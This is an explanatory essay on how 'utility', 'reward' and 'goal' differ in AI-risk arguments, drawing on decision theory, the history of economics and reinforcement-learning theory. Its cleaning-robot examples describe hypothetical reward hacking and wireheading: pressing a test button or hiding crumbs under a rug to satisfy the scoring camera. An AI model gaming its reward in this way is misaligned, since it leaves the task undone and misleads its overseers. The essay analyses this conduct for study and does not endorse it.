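# Utility maximization and reward maximization in arguments about AI risk

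## What do "utility", "reward" and "goal" mean in these arguments?

Arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous usually describe an agent that maximizes something. Some writers call it utility, others call it reward, and many just speak of the agent's goals. "Utility" comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, which philosophers and economists share. "Reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error that AI developers use on language models, robots and game-playing programs. "Goal" is an ordinary word that both fields use.

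Writers on AI risk often use "utility", "reward" and "goal" interchangeably, and this is often harmless. But an argument that holds for an agent with a utility function in the decision theorist's sense may fail for a system merely trained with rewards, or the other way round.

### Preferences and expected utility

In decision theory, an agent's preference ordering ranks its options from worst to best, possibly with ties. Such a ranking exists only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if it likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then it likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. If both conditions hold and the set of options is finite, one can assign each option a number so that the preferred of any two options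 always has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function.

So far the numbers represent only the order of the options. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 900, so we can't use such scores to weigh risks. Suppose one coin toss gives an option with a score of 2 or 4, and another gives an option with a score of 0 or 5. The first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5. If we change the 5 to a 10, the four options stay in the same order, but the second toss now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

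To get numbers that can handle risk, decision theorists ask about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through a case with three holiday destinations. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far apart the cities are, offer the traveller either a sure trip to Bangkok or a ticket whose possible prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller no longer cares which. Say this happens when the ticket has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Fix Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The ticket's expected utility, meaning the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances, is

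(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

and so Bangkok, which the traveller likes exactly as much, also gets 3/4.

The traveller can use these numbers to judge new offers. A ticket with a 50% chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam, has an expected utility of 0.5, so the traveller should keep Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.75. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 90%, the ticket's expected utility is 0.9 and the traveller should take it. The choice of scale doesn't affect these decisions. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and the 50% ticket is 3, so the traveller should still keep Bangkok.

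In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern generalized this idea. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness and transitivity, then some utility function exists for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. An agent "maximizes expected utility" in this sense if its preferences fit this pattern. It need not calculate anything, and the numbers need not measure a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people may have the same utilities for all three cities even though one dreads Amsterdam and dreams of Cardiff, while the other finds all three dismal.

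### Rewards and the policy they shape

In reinforcement learning, a machine has to learn what to do. For example, a designer who wants a robot to keep a room clean might fit it with a camera and write a rule that gives 1 point whenever the camera shows a clean room and 0 otherwise. Training then runs in a loop.

1. The robot's sensors register a situation, for instance a doorway with crumbs on the floor beyond it.
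2. The robot's policy, its current rule for choosing actions, selects one. Policies often work with probabilities, so this one might vacuum 30% of the time and drive past the other 70%.
3. The robot acts, the room changes (or stays as it was), and a number arrives. This number is the reward signal.
4. A training algorithm uses the number to adjust the policy. After a 1, it makes the actions that came before more likely in similar situations, so that the chance of vacuuming might rise from 30% to 35%.
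5. The loop starts again from the new situation, perhaps millions of times over.

Since good results often come late, the algorithm has to credit early actions for later rewards. It does so by way of the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a robot that takes three steps to clean the room and gets its single point on the third has a return of 0.81.

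Suppose there is also a button on the wall near the robot, which the engineers installed to test the circuit. Anyone who presses it sends the robot the same reward of 1 that a clean room would. If the robot can reach the button in one step, and the episode ends with the first point, pressing it yields a return of 1, which is higher than the return from cleaning. The button also makes the reward signal, the number the robot physically receives, differ from the reward function, the designer's rule for assigning reward. The two normally match, but if the robot presses the button while the room is dirty, the signal is 1 even though the rule assigns 0.

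A second, more important distinction is between the training algorithm and the trained policy, both of which people call "the agent". The algorithm processes the rewards. The policy usually takes in sensor readings and outputs actions, without receiving the reward as an input. After training, engineers typically freeze the policy and deploy the robot, which keeps acting even though it no longer gets any reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, describes the agent as having a "goal of maximizing accumulated reward". This is a fine description of the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, but whether the trained policy aims at reward, or at anything, is a separate question.

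The answer may depend partly on the algorithm. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly, as in the loop above. Others learn to estimate the return from each action and pick the action with the highest estimate, so the robot has an internal quantity that at least represents future reward. But these estimates come from past experience, so a robot that never touched the button in training may have no sensible estimate for pressing it.

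### Four cleaning robots

Picture four finished robots in the same dirty room, each within reach of the button.

The *button-presser* drives to the wall and presses the button repeatedly, leaving the crumbs where they are. Writers on AI risk call this wireheading, which means gaining reward by controlling its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The *cleaner* vacuums until the room is clean and ignores the button. If someone puts a chair in its way, it finds another route. Its preferences are about the world, specifically the state of the room, and not about its own signals or actions.

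The *habit robot* repeats the routine it learned in training, driving along the left wall and then back and forth. This cleaned the floor of the training room. In a room with a different shape, it drives the same path and misses half the crumbs, because it never compares possible outcomes.

The *spinner* turns in circles.

Psychologists can test whether a behavior is a habit or a choice that weighs outcomes. In a 1982 experiment, C. D. Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, some until they had made 100 rewarded presses and others until they had made 500. Adams then taught rats to avoid the pellets by injecting them with a nausea-inducing poison after they ate, and later gave them back the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats trained for 100 presses now pressed far less, while those trained for 500 kept pressing, if anything more vigorously. We can tell the cleaner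 from the habit robot in the same way, by changing what the outcome is worth, or what it takes to reach it, and seeing whether the behavior changes.

One can write down a utility function for each of the four, despite their differences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that history of behavior above all others.

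| Robot | A utility function that fits it | Its choice between reward in a dirty room and a clean room with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Button-presser | The total reward it receives | The reward |
| Cleaner | 1 for every hour the room is clean | The clean room |
| Habit robot | 1 if it follows its routine at every step, otherwise 0 | Wherever the routine happens to lead |
| Spinner | 1 if it spins the whole time, otherwise 0 | Neither; it spins |

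So each robot has a utility function, but only the button-presser pursues reward. It chooses actions because they bring the reward signal, even when it leaves the task undone.

The choice in the last column comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who proposed it in 2022 as a test for what Turner calls a "reward optimizer". To qualify, an agent must reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Collecting a lot of reward is not enough. In Turner's example, the agent chooses between getting the reward without any pizza and eating the pizza without any reward. Because the test depends only on choices, an agent can meet the definition without explicitly representing reward. The choice must be reliable because a habit robot whose usual path runs past the button might bump into it once, which would show very little.

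High scores in training cannot settle the matter. Suppose the engineers keep a cover over the button until training is over. The button-presser and the cleaner then behave identically, since the only way to get a point is to clean the room, and they earn the same return. The habit robot may do as well as either. All three are selected for reward, meaning that a training process kept whatever scored well. Their differences come out when someone lifts the cover or moves the walls. (The spinner would have earned nothing, and no sensible training run would have kept it.)

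Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a solution its designers did not intend, does not settle whether the agent is pursuing reward. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to drag a rug over the crumbs, which satisfies the camera used to score it. The robot may be pursuing reward, but it may just as well have learned to cover crumbs, and would keep covering them after the engineers cut the reward wire. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* returns to this point and restricts the original question to whether a trained agent comes to aim at the reward signal itself.

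"Goal" can also mean more than one thing. *Two notions of a goal*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, separates target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, the quantities an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For a person, the target state might be eating an ice cream, and the success metric might be the value that the brain's reward signal conveys while the person eats it. For the cleaner, the target state is a clean room, and it may also keep an internal score of how clean the room looks. A writer who says that an AI "has the goal of getting reward" could mean that the AI tries to bring about reward, or only that reward serves as a success metric.

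The worry about AI mostly concerns systems that are *goal-directed* in an everyday sense, meaning that they steer toward certain outcomes across varied circumstances. The button-presser and the cleaner are both goal-directed, because each looks for a way around if something blocks its path to the button or the crumbs. The habit robot stops steering toward any particular outcome once the room changes, and the spinner never steered toward one, although both formally have a utility function.

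### What "reward versus utility" can refer to

The cleaning robot has one reward signal, and it is easy to see where the signal comes from. With animals, people and more complicated machines, "reward" may point to more than one thing. In the comments under a 2019 essay by the researcher Vladimir Mikulik on the gap between reward and utility, one reader proposed to keep three levels apart:

- the *training signal*, the standard by which the training process selects. For humans, with evolution as the trainer, this is genetic fitness;
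- an *internal stand-in* for that signal, such as the mechanism in the brain that dispenses pleasure;
- the *final goal* that the agent ends up pursuing, for instance what a person would value after long reflection, which might have little to do with pleasure or with fitness.

Not every agent has all of these. An imaginary machine that engineers build from scratch to make paperclips has a final goal but no training signal, because nobody trained it. On this scheme, a rat's training signal is fitness, and pleasure is a stand-in for fitness. In a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate certain areas of their own brains by pressing a lever, and the rats pressed it frequently for long periods. They were taking control of the stand-in. As the commenter remarked, no rat tampers with itself to make itself believe that it has left many descendants.

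The cleaning robot could have the same structure. Its training signal is the number from the circuit, but it might develop an internal detector for floors that look clean and come to act to activate that detector. Such a robot could hang a photograph of a spotless room in front of its own camera, and it would do so even with the reward wire cut. Offered Turner's choice, it might ignore the button, since pressing it would not activate the detector. So it would not count as pursuing reward by a test that concerns the training signal, although it games an internal signal of its own.

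The phrase "reward versus utility" thus came to mark two different distinctions. Mikulik used it to separate the training signal, which is outside the agent, from whatever objective the trained system has internally, whether a proxy or a final goal. Another commenter had been using the same words to distinguish agents by what they pursue, with a reward maximizer pursuing its internal signal and a utility maximizer caring about something in the world. Mikulik agreed that the clash was unfortunate, having picked "utility" as a familiar word and not as a technical term.

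The levels also depend on what we treat as the trainer. If evolution is the trainer, the brain's reward signal is a stand-in for fitness. Turner's pizza example instead relies on treating learning within one lifetime as the trainer, which makes the same brain signal the training signal. A claim that people do, or don't, "maximize reward" can therefore be true in one case and false in the other.

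## How did economists separate utility from pleasure, and does the lesson carry over to reward?

Economists faced a similar confusion over the word "utility" long before anyone trained a machine with rewards. In the nineteenth century the word meant pleasure, or whatever causes it. By the 1950s it also meant a number that summarizes a person's choices. The older meaning never quite disappeared, and scholars have argued ever since about the drawbacks of keeping both.

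### From pleasure to a ranking

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure" or happiness, or to prevent pain. A coat has utility in this sense because it keeps someone warm. Bentham believed that pleasure and pain determine both what people do and what they ought to do, so he could use one quantity to explain conduct and to judge it.

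The idea entered economics in 1871, when William Stanley Jevons quoted and endorsed Bentham's definition in *The Theory of Political Economy*. The problem of economics, he wrote, was "to maximise pleasure". To show how pleasure varies, he divided a day's food into ten portions. Losing the last portion does a person little harm, but each further loss hurts more, down to starvation. So each portion adds less utility than the one before. For the same reason, people set almost no value on water, even though they can't live without it, because they usually have so much that another quart adds hardly any pleasure.

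Jevons defined utility as pleasure, but he took a person's own will as the sole criterion of what is useful to them. He assumed that anything a person desires and works for has utility for that person. He doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, so he proposed to infer them from buying and selling, much as physicists infer gravity from the swing of a pendulum.

In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would register how much pleasure a person felt from moment to moment. Nobody built one. Edgeworth also invented the indifference curve, as Moscati (2005) notes in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*. Such a curve joins all the combinations of goods that a person likes equally, and economists later used it to do without a measure of pleasure.

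The philosopher and economist John Broome writes in *Utility* (1999) that economists after Jevons stopped using "utility" for an object's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good a person receives.

In the early 1900s the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave up the idea that utility was a measurable quantity and replaced it with a scale of preferences. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) made the argument widely known. In the first part of the paper, John Hicks put Pareto's proof into words. If we know how much utility a person would get from every possible basket of goods, we can rank the baskets, but we can't work back from the ranking to the utilities. Five baskets, from worst to best, could have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; 1, 4, 9, 16, 25; or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The person's choices among baskets couldn't show which series is right.

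This undermined Jevons's law of diminishing utility. In the first series each step adds the same amount, while in the second the steps grow from 3 to 5 to 7 to 9. If behavior fits both series equally well, we can't tell from it whether each step adds less pleasure than the last.

The rate at which a person would trade one good for another stays the same when utilities are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. Suppose someone with *x* apples and *y* pears ranks baskets by the product *xy*. With 4 apples and 8 pears, their marginal utility is 8 per apple and 4 per pear, so an apple is worth 2 pears at the margin. Squaring every utility preserves the ranking and raises the marginal utilities to 512 and 256, but an apple is still worth 2 pears.

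Hicks and Allen built their theory on this rate, which they called the marginal rate of substitution. Hicks admitted that the new term would be tiresome, but he feared that economists who kept speaking of two marginal utilities would soon find a way to talk indirectly about one alone, which the proof had shown to be meaningless.

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start from purchases instead of a scale of preferences. He objected that if "utility" no longer named anything psychological, then explaining a purchase by its utility was circular. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8. The shopper could have bought 2 apples and 3 loaves for the same money, and so has revealed a preference for the first basket. Buying the second basket later is consistent with that preference only if the first has become too expensive. If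 apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, the first basket costs 10 and the second costs 7. Samuelson showed that conditions like this one yield most of the theory of consumer demand.

In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gave two reasons why economists moved from happiness to preferences as the basis of utility. Other people can observe choices but not happiness, and the older theory rested on an outdated psychology. People want many things besides states of their own minds. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and any happiness the parents get from it is secondary. Most people would also refuse a fool's paradise in which they merely believed that they had love and success, even if they could never tell the difference. Sometimes the desire produces the pleasure, as when sports fans enjoy a victory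 because they already wanted their team to win.

The objection that pleasure can't be observed would no longer apply if someone built Edgeworth's instrument for measuring it. Harsanyi's point about what people want would still hold, because even a perfect record of a parent's pleasure would not show what the parent was trying to achieve.

### Numbers without feelings

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices among lotteries, restoring some of what Pareto had discarded. We can compare the sizes of differences between their utilities, so the gap between two outcomes can be twice the gap between two others, whatever zero and unit we pick. This makes their utilities look much like the old quantities of pleasure.

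Suppose Ana can spend no nights, one night or two nights at her sister's house. She is indifferent between one night for certain and a ticket with a 70% chance of two nights and a 30% chance of none. If no nights gets a utility of 0 and two nights gets 1, the method that gave Bangkok its number gives one night 0.7. Her choices determine her utility function, but we can't learn from it how she feels about the visits, because different feelings could lead to the same choices. Perhaps the first night gives her 7 units of pleasure and the second only 3, and she chooses whatever gives her the most pleasure on average. Perhaps she gets 5 units from each night and dislikes gambling with her enjoyment. Or perhaps she dreads both nights and goes because her sister is ill and needs the company.

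Broome's *Lessons from economics* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who made the general point in 1951. We could square every number on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and then describe the person as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. Ana's utilities would become 0, 0.49 and 1, and she would make the same choices. The original scale gives the simplest description of her behavior, but Arrow thought it had no special ethical significance.

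### The quarrel over the word

Many economists went on treating these numbers as a measure of wellbeing. Broome objected to this use of the word "utility" in *Utility* (1991), the article that the 1999 chapter reprints, and was still objecting decades later, when many philosophers had adopted it too. English already has the words "good" and "wellbeing", and Broome thinks that using "utility" for the same thing does harm because the word has a different meaning in economic theory, where it summarizes preferences. In that sense, people by definition prefer whatever has the most utility for them. Anyone who then takes "utility" to mean wellbeing will conclude, without evidence, that people always prefer what is best for them.

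A subtler mistake concerns risk. Broome finds it quite plausible that a certain hour of absorbing thought is better for you than an even chance of two hours or none. Many economists have assumed that the two are equally good, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli apparently did in 1738. Broome suspects that the word "utility" led the later economists to this assumption. By the definition of expected utility, a person is neutral about risks to utility, so if utility is wellbeing, the person must be neutral about risks to wellbeing.

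Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in 1975 that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express how much importance people attach to their various needs, and so have a proper place in ethics. Broome replies that Harsanyi mistook the technical term "utility" for the ordinary English word, but grants that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better argument for the same conclusion. There may be a good case for treating these utilities as a measure of wellbeing, but neither the name nor the 1944 theorem provides it.

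The economist Amartya Sen (1991) replied to Broome the same year in *Utility*. Sen's long-standing objection was about more than the word "utility". In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he protested that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe the person's choices, interests, welfare and even idea of what ought to happen. Renaming the ordering would not enable it to do all this.

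In *Back to Bentham*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin 1997) revive the older sense of utility as "experienced utility", meaning how good or bad an outcome feels. They call the weight an outcome has in choices "decision utility". Economists had usually argued that experienced utility can't be measured and doesn't need to be, since rational people who care about their feelings will already choose what feels best. Kahneman and his colleagues reject both arguments. In arguing that pleasure can be measured, they compare it to the felt warmth of a hand, which is equally private and which psychologists measure routinely.

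They counter the second argument with the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories also misjudge past discomfort. In a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The ratings tracked the average of the worst moment and the last moments, with a correlation of 0.67. They were almost unrelated to the procedure's length (a correlation of 0.03), which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. In another experiment, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of 682 patients. The extra minute was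 unpleasant but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. In related studies, people generally chose to repeat the episode they remembered more favorably, even if it exposed them to more discomfort.

These results count against inferring people's feelings from their choices. They don't show that Bentham was right that pleasure and pain govern all human action, and Kahneman and colleagues explicitly decline to endorse that view. They also offer an evolutionary reason for the mismatch between choices and feelings. Natural selection increases fitness, which need not produce animals that maximize pleasure over time.

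### What choices can't reveal without beliefs

Another problem with revealed preference, unrelated to feelings, is that we can't tell what people want from their choices without knowing what they believe. Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him, but he chooses B because he wrongly believes it is the better drug. His choice does not show that he would rather stay ill.

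An observer can misread a whole population in this way. Broome (1999) gives an example in *Ethics out of Economics*. A river is about to flood one side of a valley, ruining the farmers there and enriching those on the other side. The government could levy a tax to prevent the flood, leaving everyone modestly prosperous. Every farmer opposes the plan, because each thinks the water will probably flood the other side. An observer who assumed that the farmers put the odds at fifty-fifty might conclude that they love to gamble, when they are only optimistic about where the water will go.

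The philosopher Daniel Hausman pressed this objection in 2000, arguing that choices reveal preferences only if we already know the chooser's beliefs. Sen had pointed out that choices depend on other things besides preferences. A polite guest may decline the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two, and we can't make sense of both choices without knowing about the guest's manners. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid the problem of belief by stating the odds on each lottery and assuming that the person accepts them.

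We can't assume that a trained robot knows which option brings reward. Suppose the cleaning robot ignores the crumbs and drives to the reward button. It may be pursuing reward. But if the button happened to light up in training whenever a second machine came to clean the floor, the robot may be pressing it to summon help. Turner's test, which offers an agent reward without the task or the task without reward, identifies a reward optimizer only if the agent can tell which option is which. So engineers running the test have to vary what the robot has learned about the button as well as the button itself.

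### Causes and objects of preference

Rewards shape what a trained policy does, and it is tempting to infer that the policy must therefore want reward. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, identifies an error of the same form in welfare economics. Suppose your preferences between comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depend on your age (*t*), and this function represents them:

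U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Comfort and excitement are objects of preference, meaning things that you rank. Age is a cause of preference, because it explains why you rank them as you do. The semicolon keeps them apart. For a fixed age, a higher number means a life that you prefer. But if comfort exceeds excitement, U also rises as *t* rises, and it would be a mistake to conclude that you like getting older. Dividing U by t/100 gives another function, V, which represents the same preferences at every age:

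V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

Here are both functions, with natural logarithms, for two lives and two ages.

| Life on offer | U at 30 | U at 60 | V at 30 | V at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 comfort, 40 excitement | 3.81 | 3.93 | 12.70 | 6.55 |
| 40 comfort, 60 excitement | 3.97 | 3.85 | 13.24 | 6.42 |

You prefer the exciting life at 30 and the comfortable one at 60, whichever function we use. But for the comfortable life, U rises with age while V falls by almost half. These changes can't both show how you feel about ageing, and neither does, because the functions don't include any preferences you may have about age.

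An addiction comes closer to training. Suppose whisky is addictive, so that the more a person drank yesterday (*w₁*), the more weight whisky gets against bread today (*w₂* and *b₂*). Broome represents today's preferences by

U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂

The utility function w₁w₂ + b₂ rises with yesterday's whisky, w₁, but it doesn't follow that the person is glad to have drunk it. Dividing by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences but falls with yesterday's whisky. The economist Menahem Yaari once made this mistake in a model of addiction, by assuming that whatever raises such a function is good for the person.

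The rewards a robot received in training may shape its preferences, as yesterday's whisky may shape a drinker's preferences today. If the trained policy has preferences at all, we can write them as U(x; r), where *x* is an outcome it can choose and *r* is its history of reward. Suppose one robot was rewarded for clean floors and an otherwise identical one for closed blinds. Their histories may explain why the first now goes to the crumbs and the second to the windows. But each robot ranks only outcomes, with its history held fixed, so it makes no sense to say that a robot has more utility because it collected more reward in training.

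Whether future reward is among the outcomes in *x* is a separate question. Broome warns that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. For example, the drinker's past whisky caused a preference for more whisky. Past rewards likewise gave the button-presser a preference for more reward, but they gave the cleaner a preference for clean floors. So the inference "reward trained it, therefore it wants reward" is invalid, though its conclusion may still be true of a particular system. To find out, we need evidence about what that system learned.

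Human learning has the same structure. Harsanyi accepts that people acquire many of their drives through the Law of Effect, the psychological principle that satisfying results strengthen a behavior and frustrating results weaken it. But he denies that people want only satisfaction. For example, someone may like a stranger whose accent recalls a kind teacher from years ago. The teacher's kindness caused the liking, but the person they like is the stranger.

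### Where the economic parallel fails

The history of utility is a useful warning, but reward is not related to utility in the way pleasure is. Economists separated a number, utility, from a feeling, pleasure, whereas a reward signal is already a number, and nothing in the training loop requires anyone to feel it. Reward does act somewhat like pleasure, which Kahneman and colleagues describe as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something important, such as eating energy-rich food. A reward of 1 similarly makes the preceding actions more likely. But pleasure is also an experience, and the fact that a signal adjusts a policy gives us no reason to think that the robot enjoys it. The findings about experienced utility therefore have no ready counterpart in a trained machine.

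Another difference is that economists compute utilities from choices they have already observed, whereas a reward reaches the learner from outside and helps determine what it will choose. Squaring Ana's utilities changed only our description of her, but squaring the robot's rewards can change how it behaves. Suppose one cleaning routine earns 3 points for certain, and another earns 5 points with a 45% chance and otherwise 1. Training will tend to favor the first, which has the higher average (3 against 2.8). If the engineers square the points, the first routine earns 9 and the second averages 11.8, so training will tend to favor the second.

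Economists could also ignore where preferences come from without much harm. Rational choice theory usually takes preferences as fixed and given (Dietrich and List 2010). Broome's point about causes corrected a few errors in welfare economics, but it matters much more for trained systems, because the origin of their preferences is the main point in dispute.

Finally, economists and AI developers can observe different things. Economists had plenty of records of people's choices but couldn't observe their feelings, which was one of their main reasons for dropping feelings from the theory. AI developers have an exact log of every reward but can't see what the policy prefers, if it prefers anything. They can easily mistake the logged reward for that preference. To find out what the policy prefers, they have to watch it in situations where its possible goals conflict, such as a dirty room with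 the button uncovered.

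## Is a reward function the same thing as a utility function?

A reward function and a utility function are related but different. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, while a utility function assigns a number to a complete outcome. Adding up the rewards gives a score for the whole outcome, so every reward function determines a utility function. Only certain kinds of preferences can be represented by a reward function, and many different reward functions can represent the same preferences.

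### Scoring steps and scoring whole histories

Call the full record of what an agent observes and does a history, *h*. A policy makes some histories more likely than others. Write P(h | π) for the probability that policy π leads to history *h*. An agent that maximizes expected utility over histories picks the policy for which this sum is highest:

Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

The sum runs over all histories, and *u* can be any function that gives each history a number. An agent that maximizes expected return picks the policy for which a slightly different sum is highest:

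Σ P(h | π) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The expression in brackets is the return of *h*. If we define u(h) as that return, the two sums are identical, so maximizing expected return is a special case of maximizing expected utility.

Not every *u* has this form. The colonoscopy patients in Toronto rated the procedure roughly by the average of its worst and last moments. Suppose a patient's discomfort is 2 in the first minute and 8 in the second, so the rating is 8. If a third minute at 4 follows, the rating falls to 6, and the patient remembers the procedure as less bad. But if the minute at 4 comes straight after the minute at 2, the rating rises from 2 to 4. Since adding the same minute can lower or raise the rating depending on what came before, the rating can't be a sum of fixed scores for each minute.

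### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy had described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both were right, a good enough reward maximizer would be an intelligent machine.

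*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions that preferences must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a preference ordering over histories and over lotteries among histories. One policy serves the goal better than another if it leads to a preferred lottery. A reward function expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected return gives the same order.

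Bowling and colleagues start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The holiday example already used the first two, completeness and transitivity. Under the third, independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Under the fourth, continuity, if someone ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some lottery between apple and chocolate must be exactly as good as the banana, just as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff was exactly as good as Bangkok.

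Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function over histories, which in a trivial sense makes Sutton right. We can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, and the rewards then add up to the utility. For the patient, the minute at 4 would earn 2 points when it follows the 8 and lose 2 points when it follows the 2. But calculating this reward requires remembering the entire history, while the standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning, called a *Markov* reward, depends only on the latest step.

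To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any single step *t* and any two continuations, A and B. Write t·A for the history in which *t* comes first and A follows. Under the axiom, putting *t* in front shrinks the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and this factor is the same whatever A and B are:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

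An axiom about preferences can't be stated in terms of utilities, so Bowling and colleagues state theirs as indifference between two lotteries. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and the second gives t·B with the same probability and otherwise A. Suppose γ(t) is 0.5, the step t is worth 2, A is worth 4 and B is worth 0. Then t·A is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and t·B is worth 2. The expected utility of the first lottery is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 0 = 8/3, and that of the second is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 = 8/3.

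They then prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward function *r* and discount γ yield a utility function that represents the preferences and obeys this rule:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying the rule repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of discounted rewards. If γ is the same at every step, this sum is the ordinary return. If γ is always 1, the sum is undiscounted. A γ of 0 at any step removes all later rewards from the sum, as the end of an episode does. The preferences determine the discount, so a designer who picks 0.9 for convenience is also making a claim about the goal.

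The fifth axiom excludes goals in which the value of one step depends on another. For example, a diner who wants variety might prefer soup for dinner after a lunch of pizza, and pizza after a lunch of soup. Changing the lunch reverses the ranking of the dinners, which no shrinking factor can do. The diner's preferences can still satisfy the first four axioms, so they are coherent and have a utility function, but no Markov reward over single meals expresses them.

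A reward signal may not be enough to represent an agent's preferences, even if earlier events never change how the agent ranks possible continuations. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that such preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards. In a card game, for example, doubling the stakes doubles the importance of whatever comes next. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition.

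Bowling and colleagues prove their result for two cases. In the first, the preferences belong to the agent, which can work out the reward from its own observations. In the second, they belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and sends it a reward at each step. Most AI training resembles the second case, where the reward function summarizes the designer's preferences, and the theorem does not imply that the agent will come to share them.

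### A task that no standard reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that there are simple tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one, an agent with two possible actions must take a different action in each of two situations.

For the cleaning robot, the situations could be the kitchen and the hall, which it visits in turn, and the actions could be vacuuming and mopping. The engineers want it to vacuum one room and mop the other, but they don't mind which room gets which treatment. Let K be the total discounted reward the robot collects in the kitchen and H the total it collects in the hall, each depending on the action it takes there.

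| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen, mop the hall | K(vacuum) + H(mop) | Yes |
| Mop the kitchen, vacuum the hall | K(mop) + H(vacuum) | Yes |
| Vacuum both | K(vacuum) + H(vacuum) | No |
| Mop both | K(mop) + H(mop) | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, because both totals contain the same four terms. So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the engineers choose.

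The engineers can fix this by including a record of what the robot did in the kitchen in its situation. They can then give the robot 1 point in the hall for doing the other thing. Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends on both the task and how the designer describes the situations.

No Markov reward makes the optimal policies on a grid exactly those that always move in the same direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that if two policies are both optimal, any policy that follows one in some states and the other elsewhere is optimal too. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, so is playing rock every time.

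Abel and colleagues also measured how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any reward singled out each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

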